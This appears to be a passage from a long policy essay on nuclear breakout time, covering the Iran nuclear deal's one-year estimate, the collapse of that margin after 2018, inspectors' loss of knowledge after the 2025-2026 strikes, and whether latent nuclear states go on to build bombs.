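Unless the rival builds faster, its new weapons will arrive after the violator's, but they can still deter a breakout if the rival can survive the delay. So Schelling and Schell disagree mainly about whether the first state to rearm would gain a decisive lead that it could use. Schell thought the most important question about a disarmed world was whether any nation could defeat or blackmail another by rearming suddenly, and he insisted that each state's capacity to rebuild must be able to survive an attack. He also suggested missile defences, which might stop the few untested weapons that a violator could produce at first.

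Protecting the capacity to rebuild would be difficult. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz propose burying it in deep tunnels at scattered sites. Ford replies that a state would have to protect the entire chain, from the stores of nuclear material to the assembly plants, the missiles and the communications between them. An attacker might stop the rebuilding by destroying one link, whereas it would have to find a submarine at sea to destroy a missile on board. Kahn pointed out that ten hidden bombs, which would hardly matter to a rival with a thousand, could matter enormously to a rival with none. This is a good argument for stopping at a low number of weapons instead of going to zero.

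Mazarr thought states were highly unlikely to plan to fire their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is not reassured, and his doubt is reasonable because a government that expects to lose its advantage within weeks may not stick to its peacetime doctrine. Waltz warned of a different danger, that a state could seize some territory while nobody had weapons ready. Once the victim had rebuilt its bombs, it would have to threaten nuclear war to recover a single city, and the aggressor might not believe the threat.

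In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) denies that a handful of bombs would be worth so much. He argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but wars end when armies face defeat. In the American Civil War the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, yet the Confederacy fought on until its armies were surrounded. He adds that the great powers would not have disarmed unless they believed this, and that they would have prepared a swift response with conventional forces.

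The Civil War comparison doesn't answer Schelling's scenario, in which the first bombs fall on the rival's weapons plants. Bollfrass also assumes good relations between the United States and Russia, reasoning that disarmament could not have happened without them. But relations can sour after a treaty is in force, and that is when rapid rearmament becomes dangerous. Conventional forces might be able to enforce the treaty against a small state, but Schell accepts in *The Power of Abolition* that only a return to nuclear arms could stop Russia if it broke the agreement.

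Bollfrass is more convincing when he doubts that the urge to strike first would be irresistible. Schelling himself counts about eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including Korea and Vietnam, which the United States failed to win. But few of the opponents in those wars were close to having a bomb, so the nuclear side did not risk losing its advantage by waiting.

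The closest precedent for Schelling's race is the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. The United States knew that other countries would eventually catch up, but it did not attack the Soviet programme. This is evidence against Schelling's argument, although the American government was under much less time pressure than a state with a three-month lead would be. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues expected the monopoly to erode over the next five to twenty years.

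## How was Iran's one-year breakout time calculated?

The consultants of 1946 could only roughly estimate how long a state would need to turn power-reactor fuel into bombs. By 2015 inspectors had spent years counting Iran's centrifuges and weighing its uranium, so negotiators could calculate a breakout time from measured quantities. That July, Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran could previously have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and that the limits would extend that time to at least a year.

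### How much work a bomb takes

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas called uranium hexafluoride and spin it in centrifuges. Each machine separates the two isotopes only slightly, so a plant links many centrifuges into cascades. The plant produces enriched uranium and a depleted waste stream called tails.

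Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the work W is:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either isotope, so W measures how thoroughly the plant has separated the two.

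The calculation ends when Iran has enough uranium enriched to 90%, about 28 kilograms, to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, and a skilled designer could use less.

Heinonen, in his estimates for the Washington Institute, put the work needed to make this much from natural uranium at about 5,000 units. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been doing between 0.75 and 1 unit of work a year. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, which gives:

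- At 1 unit each: 5,000 ÷ 5,060 = 0.99 years, or about 12 months
- At 0.75 units each: 5,000 ÷ 3,795 = 1.32 years, or about 16 months

### The head start from enriched uranium

Iran could have started partly from enriched uranium, because the deal let it keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, a level suitable for power-reactor fuel. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute has published figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin that show how much enrichment work remains from different starting enrichment levels. The table combines these figures with the formula above, again assuming that the tails contain 0.4% uranium-235.

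| Starting material | Feed needed per kg of 90% uranium | Work per kg | Work for one bomb's worth | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 288 kg | 170 units | 4,730 units | 0% |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 27 kg | 63 units | 1,760 units | 63% |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 4.6 kg | 18 units | 490 units | 90% |

The total for natural uranium is a little below Heinonen's 5,000 because it depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste.

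Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and at 20% only four of them are left, so the plant has far less material to process in the remaining steps.

The permitted 300 kilograms of hexafluoride contained about 200 kilograms of uranium. At Garwin's rates, Iran could have turned that into roughly 7 of the 28 kilograms it needed, saving about 800 units of work. The remaining 4,200 units would have taken 10 months at the higher IR-1 rate and 13 months at the lower one. The official figure of a year falls within this range.

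With more low-enriched uranium, the time would have been much shorter. Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, assumed a smaller bomb and 0.79 units per machine, and also arrived at 12 months for 5,060 machines fed with natural uranium. With about a tonne of low-enriched hexafluoride to feed in, the same machines would need only 2.9 months. The 9,000 machines that Iran was running before the deal would have needed 6.8 months with natural uranium and 1.6 months with the low-enriched stock. By these estimates, cutting the number of machines to 5,060 without reducing the stock would have added little more than a month to the breakout time, while removing the stock alone would have added about five.

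### Which limits the deal set, and for how long

Most of the limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| What the limit affected | What Iran accepted | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines enriching | At most 5,060 IR-1s, at the Natanz plant | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Performance of machines | Only small-scale tests of better models, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
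| Size of the stock | At most 300 kg of hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Level of the stock | No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Spare machines | Storage under continuous IAEA monitoring | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Other sites | All enrichment at Natanz; no nuclear material at Fordow, a plant built underground | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Secret production of machines | Surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
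| Secret supply of uranium | Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Iran also agreed not to work with plutonium or uranium metal for 15 years. It accepted a ban with no end date on several activities useful for designing a bomb, such as simulating nuclear explosions on a computer. The United States left the deal in 2018, long before any of the dates in the table.

### What would happen after year ten

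The number of advanced centrifuges Iran could install after the tenth year was not in the deal's public text but in a confidential plan, which the Associated Press obtained in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) used that plan to estimate the breakout time at the end of year 13. Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 machines of two better models, which together would do about 12,500 units of work a year. One cascade each of two still more advanced models would add about 2,000. The total of 14,567 units was roughly three times what the IR-1s could do, so the institute divided 12 months by three to get four. A year earlier, it had estimated six months.

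The institute acknowledged that simple scaling may make the breakout time look too short. Its estimate also relied on machines that might have underperformed. The IR-4 had not worked well, and the IR-8, the most advanced model, had not yet enriched any uranium. Still, the plan conflicts with the Arms Control Association's statement that limits in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's total enrichment capacity the same.

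President Obama had already said publicly that the breakout time would fall. He told NPR in April 2015 that Iran might have advanced centrifuges in years 13 to 15 of the deal, and that by then breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). Opponents of the deal repeated the remark for months, and the State Department said he had misspoken. In a second interview that August, he said the time would shrink to roughly what it was before the deal, "a matter of months" (Michigan Public, *Obama*, 2015).

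The four-month estimate for year 13 fits his second answer better. His first could have come true a few years later, because the plan set no limits on several centrifuge models after year 13 and the cap on the stock would end two years later. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, with the stock held at 300 kilograms, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1s to break out within four weeks. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran intended to build up quickly after year 13 to 100,000 units of work a year, more than 65,000 IR-1s could do. For year 15, some experts who contributed to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, expected a breakout time of two to three months, and others expected only a few weeks.

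Obama thought the deal was worth having anyway. It would provide more than a decade in which Iran's government or its interests might change. If they did not, a later president would know more about the programme and have the same military options. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, replied that the deal only delayed the threat. Both men expected the breakout time to shrink eventually, but they disagreed about how much the delay was worth.

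### Were the inputs right?

Eight days before the deal was concluded, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that the true breakout time would be about three months. He accepted the administration's arithmetic but changed three of its inputs:

- A bomb might need only 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which would cut 12 months to six.
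- Iran could turn part of its solid uranium enriched to nearly 20% back into gas, which would cut six months to four.
- It could reinstall stored centrifuges, starting with about 1,000 of a better model called the IR-2m, which would cut four months to three.

The final text largely dealt with the nearly-20% uranium. Iran had to make it into reactor fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it, and for 15 years could not build a plant to turn the plates back into gas.

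The former American negotiator Richard Nephew had already replied to Kuperman about the size of the bomb in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He argued that a state risking so much on its first bomb would want to be sure it worked and would not skimp on material. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about how cautious Iran would be. Lincy and Milhollin based their estimate on 16 kilograms in the finished core, the amount in an Iraqi design that had circulated on the nuclear black market.

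Nephew also doubted that Iran could install its spare centrifuges quickly. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, and machines installed carelessly tend to break. He opposed destroying the spares, because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and a lawful factory would make secret production harder to spot. But Iran could have shortened the breakout time without reinstalling all 13,000 spares, which was the most serious weakness in the official figure. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that reinstalling the IR-2ms alone would cut it to seven months, and thought Iran would probably do so.

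The performance of the IR-1 mattered just as much, since a machine that works a third faster cuts the time by a quarter. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested an output that the Washington Institute converts to about 1.3 units a year, which would cut the breakout time to seven or eight months. Nephew thought 1 unit was reasonable because it matched eight years of operation, during which Iran wanted a large stock and had little reason to run its machines slowly. The United States also ran a cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions, according to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

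Iran might also let its stock grow. Its machines would keep producing low-enriched uranium, so it had to keep exporting or diluting the excess. Gary Gambill, a critic of the negotiations writing for the think tank FPRI, pointed out that Iran could stop doing this and blame a broken plant or a late shipment. At the production rates that Lincy and Milhollin report, 5,060 machines would take five to six months to raise the stock from 300 kilograms to the roughly one tonne needed for a bomb. Inspectors would see the stock growing, but governments might spend those months arguing over whether the excuse was genuine.

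### What the calculation leaves out

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation leaves out turning the enriched gas into metal, machining a core, combining it with explosives and other parts, and probably fitting the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association reports that former American officials thought this could take about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated about two years. Nephew considered having a single crude bomb the worst position for a new nuclear state, because it invites attack without providing a reliable way to retaliate. Gambill thought Iran would want enough material for at least two or three bombs, which would take correspondingly longer to produce.

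These omissions make the danger look closer than it was, but there is a good reason to end the count once a state has enough material for a bomb. Enrichment takes place in large plants that inspectors can watch, while the later work is easier to hide and harder for outsiders to measure. Kuperman added that once enough time had passed, Iran could announce that it had a bomb and would use it if attacked. Other governments would not know for sure whether it was bluffing.

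The one-year figure also left out covert breakout. About 1,400 IR-2ms in a hidden hall could enrich uranium as fast as the whole permitted plant, judging by their past output in Iran's cascades. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges could not prevent this, so the deal relied on surveillance of centrifuge parts and uranium ore, and on a procedure for inspecting suspicious places. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days of a request for access, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The process could therefore take 24 days, in addition to any time the agency had already spent asking for explanations.

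A breakout time also doesn't measure whether a state wants a bomb. The Arms Control Association warns that relying too heavily on such estimates can make a weapon seem inevitable and distract from the political reasons a government might have for building one. In 2012 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran weighed advantages and drawbacks in its nuclear decisions, and that other countries could therefore influence it. Obama argued that the limits should not depend on reading Iran's intentions, and that the deal was good whether or not Iran's government was open to change.

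### Why negotiators used it anyway

Negotiators could use breakout time to compare very different concessions. For example, they could calculate how it would change if Iran kept more centrifuges but gave up more uranium. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, Energy Secretary Moniz (2015) said the deal's verification would give the United States "ample time to respond" to a violation. Gambill quotes Gary Samore, a former White House arms-control official, as saying the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and American allies.

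The deal also tried to shorten the time governments would need to decide on a response. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them, so Russia or China could not prevent their return, and the United States, Britain or France could ensure it.

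For an open breakout, Heinonen's estimates for detection and formal action by the IAEA's board come to about a month at most. Adding 30 days for the sanctions gives about two months. A breakout time of a year would therefore leave governments ten months to apply pressure or prepare an attack, compared with a month at most under the earlier breakout time of two or three months.

Gambill questioned whether the extra months were worth much. He argued that the United States or Israel could bomb the plants within weeks, and that a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to give in to diplomacy. Iran might be more cautious, he thought, if it expected an immediate attack. He may have been right about Iran's resolve, but a longer breakout time still allows an early attack, and it also gives governments time to confirm what is happening and try something else first.

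The provision for automatically restoring sanctions was also temporary. The resolution was due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption and three months before the limit on the number of centrifuges would expire. Governments would therefore have lost their fastest collective response just before Iran's breakout time began to shrink.

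## What happened to Iran's breakout time after 2018?

Iran's one-year breakout time lasted from January 2016 to July 2019. The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later, before any of the deal's limits on enrichment had expired, Iran began to exceed them one by one. By early 2023 it needed less than two weeks to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants, inspectors have been unable to supply the figures that a breakout estimate needs.

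### From a year to less than two weeks

President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. The next day Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. In 2016 Iran had twice slightly exceeded the deal's limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. But Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms. He said that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and that Iran could obey every limit and still end up on the verge of a breakout.

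By November 2018 the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted. Iran kept to the limits for a year, while European governments tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. Iran then announced a new step away from the deal about every 60 days. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its uranium stock and the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment. In November it resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer respect any limit on its number of centrifuges. The largest steps came in 2021, when it began enriching to 20% in January and to 60% in April.

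| Date | Iran's position | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Within the deal's enrichment limits | About 12 months |
| Mid-2020 | More than 1.5 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, nearly eight times the limit | 3 to 6 months |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg enriched to 60% | About 12 days, according to a Pentagon official |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg enriched to 60% | Less than two weeks |
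| November 2026 | Unknown | No reliable figure |

The 60% material mattered so much because most of the enrichment work had already been done. By the formula in the previous section, making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,730 units of work from natural uranium but only about 120 from uranium at 60%. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could have done those 120 units in 9 to 12 days, not counting the time to rearrange them. By 2025 Iran had many more centrifuges, and better ones.

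At that point breakout time became a poor guide to the danger, because it could hardly fall any further while the stock of 60% uranium kept growing. Between February 2023 and June 2025 the stock grew fivefold, to 440.9 kilograms. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA associates with one bomb. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said in an interview that the stock could yield up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

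### Why compliance did not save the deal

Inspectors could certify that Iran was keeping its commitments, but Iran had no way to make the United States keep its own. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so a president could leave it without notice. Forty-seven Republican senators had told Iran's leaders as much in an open letter in March 2015. Iran's negotiators responded with a clause in the deal saying that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

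The two sides could also reverse their concessions at different speeds. The United States needed 180 days to reimpose its sanctions. Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled most of its centrifuges. Once it started to rebuild, it took about a year to cut its breakout time to between three and six months.

This looks like the commitment problem with the roles reversed. Iran gave up bargaining power, and the United States then demanded more. Within two weeks of leaving the deal, the United States published twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment. But the change of president explains the withdrawal at least as well as Iran's loss of bargaining power does. Iran had already lost that power in 2016, when the Obama administration kept the deal, and Trump had campaigned against it.

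Iran's compliance had some value because it kept other governments on Iran's side for a while. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the deal's automatic procedure to restore the old UN sanctions. Most members of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt, arguing that a state that had left the deal could not use the procedure.

### Expiring limits or American withdrawal?

Supporters of the deal blame the withdrawal for what followed, and the deal's timetable supports their view. When the bombing began in June 2025, the cap on the number of centrifuges was due to last another seven months, and the caps on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stock were due to last more than five years. If Iran had kept to these caps, it would have had no 60% uranium and a breakout time of about a year.

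Opponents reply that Iran's breakout time would have fallen to much the same level later, as the deal's limits expired. The estimates in the previous section support them, putting it at about four months by 2029 and between a few weeks and three months by 2031. They can also argue that the withdrawal does not explain how far Iran went, since it could have protested against sanctions with smaller steps that were easier to undo. Iran began enriching to 60% almost three years after Trump left the deal, when his successor was trying to rejoin it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, points out that Iran also started to cut back inspectors' access that year. Iran did have a further grievance, because the move to 60% came days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel.

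The US withdrawal explains the timing of the collapse in Iran's breakout time better than the deal's expiry dates do. The expiry dates help explain why the deal had too few defenders in Washington to survive a change of president, although permanent limits might have been impossible to negotiate. Nobody can know whether Iran would have used its greater freedom after 2029, or whether its government would have changed by then. Obama thought the extra years were worth having because of this uncertainty, and the United States gave up most of them by withdrawing.

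### Six years of warning

Iran broke the limits slowly and in public. Detection time (D in the inequality D + C + R < B) was close to zero, because Iran announced its breaches and inspectors confirmed them. Breakout time (B) was still about a year at the first breach, so governments had time to respond, and they kept receiving reminders. UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) reported one of Grossi's warnings to the IAEA's board, and UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) reported another.

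The United States and the Europeans could not agree on what to do. The Trump administration added sanctions. The Biden administration and the Europeans tried to negotiate a return to the deal in 2021 and 2022, but failed. Britain, France and Germany could have restored the UN sanctions at any time, but did not start the procedure until August 2025. The sanctions came back on 28 September, more than six years after Iran's first breach and three weeks before the procedure was due to lapse.

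Governments had a reasonable case for patience, since US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. The one-year target was also designed for a sudden dash, which would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Iran instead shortened its breakout time in small steps, none of which obviously justified a war. Governments can use a breakout time to estimate how long they may be able to wait, but they still have to decide which step calls for sanctions, talks or military action.

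Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, but not in response to inspectors detecting a dash for a bomb. On 12 June, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection, which the agency cancelled after the attack.

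### What the bombing did to inspectors' knowledge

The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks continued until 24 June. Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have since claimed that the country no longer enriches uranium, and in June 2026 FDD found no public evidence that enrichment had resumed at the declared plants. But the stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

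The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, and by November 2026 it had missed about 17 months of checks.

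Inspectors have lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material and equipment are, which they maintain by combining counts, seals and cameras. After a long gap, they have to count everything again, and they may not be able to tell whether what they find is all that exists. For uranium, they can compare the new count with a good one from June 2025. They have no such count for centrifuges, because since February 2021 Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that there was "a real risk" that Iran had moved centrifuges to an undeclared site, Defense One (2026) reported.

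So bombing caused only part of the loss. Some of it was more than four years old, and Iran also refused access that its inspection agreement requires. The loss was not total at first, either. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors to every undamaged site except a power station in the early stages of construction, but to none of the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post therefore exaggerates in calling the agency "completely blind" since June 2025.

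Iran explained its refusal in a letter that February. It argued that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while the threat of attack continued, and that removing the threat would make further cooperation possible. The agency replied that Iran's legal duties applied whether or not the threat was removed. The agency was right about the law, but Iran had the same worry that Coe and Vaynman found behind Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s. If an inspector established where the uranium was, the agency would report the location to member governments, including the two that had bombed Iran eight months earlier.

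Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. In early February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images didn't show whether the vehicles were there to move the uranium, repair damage or do something unrelated. The agency asked to inspect the complex, and Iran refused.

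### The war of 2026

According to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, less than 48 hours before the next attack. On 27 February the IAEA reported that negotiations were continuing, with technical discussions expected in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the IAEA stopped its inspections again. Between then and November it reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

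How soon Iran could now make enough material for a bomb depends on how much uranium it can reach and how many working centrifuges it has, and inspectors know neither. The table uses the previous section's formula and its comparison of 1,400 IR-2m centrifuges with the whole plant permitted in 2015. The two centrifuge halls in the table are hypothetical, and the times don't include building them.

| Uranium Iran can reach | Hidden hall with 200 IR-2ms | Hidden hall with 1,400 IR-2ms |
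|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 6.5 to 9 years | 11 to 15 months |
| Its stock at up to 5% | 2 to 2.6 years | 3.5 to 4.5 months |
| Its stock at 60% | 2 to 3 months | 9 to 12 days |

If Iran has no working centrifuges, it must build some before any of these breakout estimates applies. If it has a large hidden centrifuge hall and can recover the 60% uranium, its breakout time is about what it was before the bombing.

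Supporters of the strikes can fairly argue that an uncertain estimate for a ruined programme is better than a precise estimate of two weeks for a working one. Iran has very probably lost most of its capacity, and it would need to recover the uranium, possibly from under rubble, under satellite surveillance. But governments that fear a bomb tend to plan for the worst plausible case. The bombing reduced Iran's visible capacity much more than it improved that worst case, and it also left those governments without the inspectors who could have ruled it out.

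### A deal without inspectors

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the war. *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* (Landers and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) published the text as an American official had dictated it. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to lift its naval blockade within 30 days. They had 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final agreement on enrichment and sanctions. At a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision.

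Diluting the 60% uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium would raise the work needed for a first bomb from about 120 units to 1,760, so the same centrifuges would take about 14 times as long. But it would leave Iran with almost nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed. Where that uranium ended up would therefore matter almost as much as the dilution itself. According to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026), Trump still appeared to want the uranium shipped abroad, and Iran wanted to keep it.

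Both governments were to maintain the status quo until they reached a final agreement. Nobody could verify this on the nuclear side, because inspectors did not know what the status quo was. A week after the signing, Grossi insisted that inspections would take place. An Iranian deputy foreign minister wrote the same day that there was no plan for access to the attacked sites, and that the final agreement would settle the matter. The promise not to use force broke down two weeks after the mediators announced the deal, when the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and struck back.

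By November 2026 the inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the IAEA had asked Iran to take at least "incremental steps" towards letting them in. The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

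In early December, no direct talks were planned, Ravid reported in *Scoop* (2026) for Axios. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its blockade before any meeting, and American officials refused to make concessions in exchange for one. Qatar had proposed an interim bargain in which the United States would end the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites. Negotiations on the nuclear programme would follow. Iran was studying the proposal and the White House had not responded, according to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026). Trump had said he would not decide what to do next before the new year.

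## Do states that could build a bomb quickly go on to build one?

Iran came within two weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb mostly by using declared plants, and the NPT sets no limit on how far its members may enrich. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned of this kind of approach in a 1976 essay (reprinted in Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). He expected that within about ten years many countries, including some that had promised not to make bombs, could come within hours of having one without plainly breaking the promise. Inspectors look for material diverted from peaceful use, but a state that may lawfully hold bomb material need not divert any until it has decided to build the bomb.

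Wohlstetter worried most about plutonium, which forms in the fuel of ordinary power reactors. To extract a few kilograms from used fuel, a government needs a plant that can handle tonnes of highly radioactive material by remote control, which he thought would cost $75 million to $100 million. But the nuclear industry planned to separate plutonium routinely and mix it into fresh fuel, and a laboratory costing about $235,000 could extract it from the fresh fuel. A government with separated plutonium could turn it into metal for a bomb in about a week. Wohlstetter pointed out that a state could lawfully get closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when American bombs lay in crates and the country had no skilled teams to assemble them.

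A government could build nuclear plants for electricity and decide later whether to build a bomb. But Wohlstetter knew that earlier alarms had been false. In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states might need only six years to get the bomb. Only three more countries tested one in the 22 years after Britain's first test in 1952. The forecasters had assumed that states able to build a bomb would do so, roughly in order of technical skill. Wohlstetter thought political will mattered more than skill, and that alliances had reduced demand for the bomb.

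### The record

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 32 states that had at some time operated a plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used fuel, known as reprocessing.

| States that have had enrichment or reprocessing | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Built nuclear weapons | 10 | 31% |
| Had a weapons programme at some point but built none | 17 | 53% |
| Never had a weapons programme | 5 | 16% |

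Ten of these states, or 31%, built a bomb. That figure overstates how often capacity leads to a bomb, because some of the ten had already decided to build one and built their plants for that purpose. The United States, for example, had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when it entered the Second World War, and it built its plants for the bomb project.

The table is less reassuring about motives, since 27 of the 32 states had a weapons programme at some time. Whitlark and Mehta also found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic strength explain which states acquire these plants, and that energy needs generally do not. Capacity is therefore poor evidence that a state will build a bomb, but reasonable evidence that it has thought about its security in nuclear terms. Even the second inference needs care, because a state's weapons programme may have come long before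 its capacity. Japan is among the 27, presumably because its scientists did some bomb research during the Second World War, long before it had a nuclear industry.

Japan is the longest-running and clearest case of a state that could build a bomb quickly and has not. It belongs to the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections and has had an openly civilian programme since the 1970s. Between 1968 and 1976 the United States alone sent it 104 kilograms of separated plutonium and 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for research. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make at least a crude bomb within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. Wohlstetter used Japan as his example of an industrial power that might decide to build an advanced nuclear force in the 1980s or 1990s. Japan made no such decision, even though China enlarged its arsenal and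 North Korea started to work on a bomb in that period.

Japan has had the capacity to build a bomb for half a century and has not built one, which is evidence against treating capacity as intent. But Japan has a defence treaty with the United States, and many of the other latent states that never armed had similar protection. The five latent states without any weapons programme are Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, all now members of NATO. Because many of the states in the record had little need for a bomb of their own, the record is a weaker guide to how a state without a powerful protector would behave.

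Protectors have also used their position to stop allies from getting closer to a bomb. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to tell Seoul that its whole security relationship with Washington was at stake. South Korea's later restraint partly reflects American pressure. Other programmes were stopped by force. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq kept working towards a bomb after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and its programme ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. A count of states that never built a bomb therefore includes both states that did not want one and states that others prevented from building one.

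If security guarantees explain much of the restraint, weaker guarantees could mean less restraint. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes nuclear arms as a legitimate policy option in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine now that the United States is openly reconsidering its commitments.

### Can a state deter attack with a bomb it has not built?

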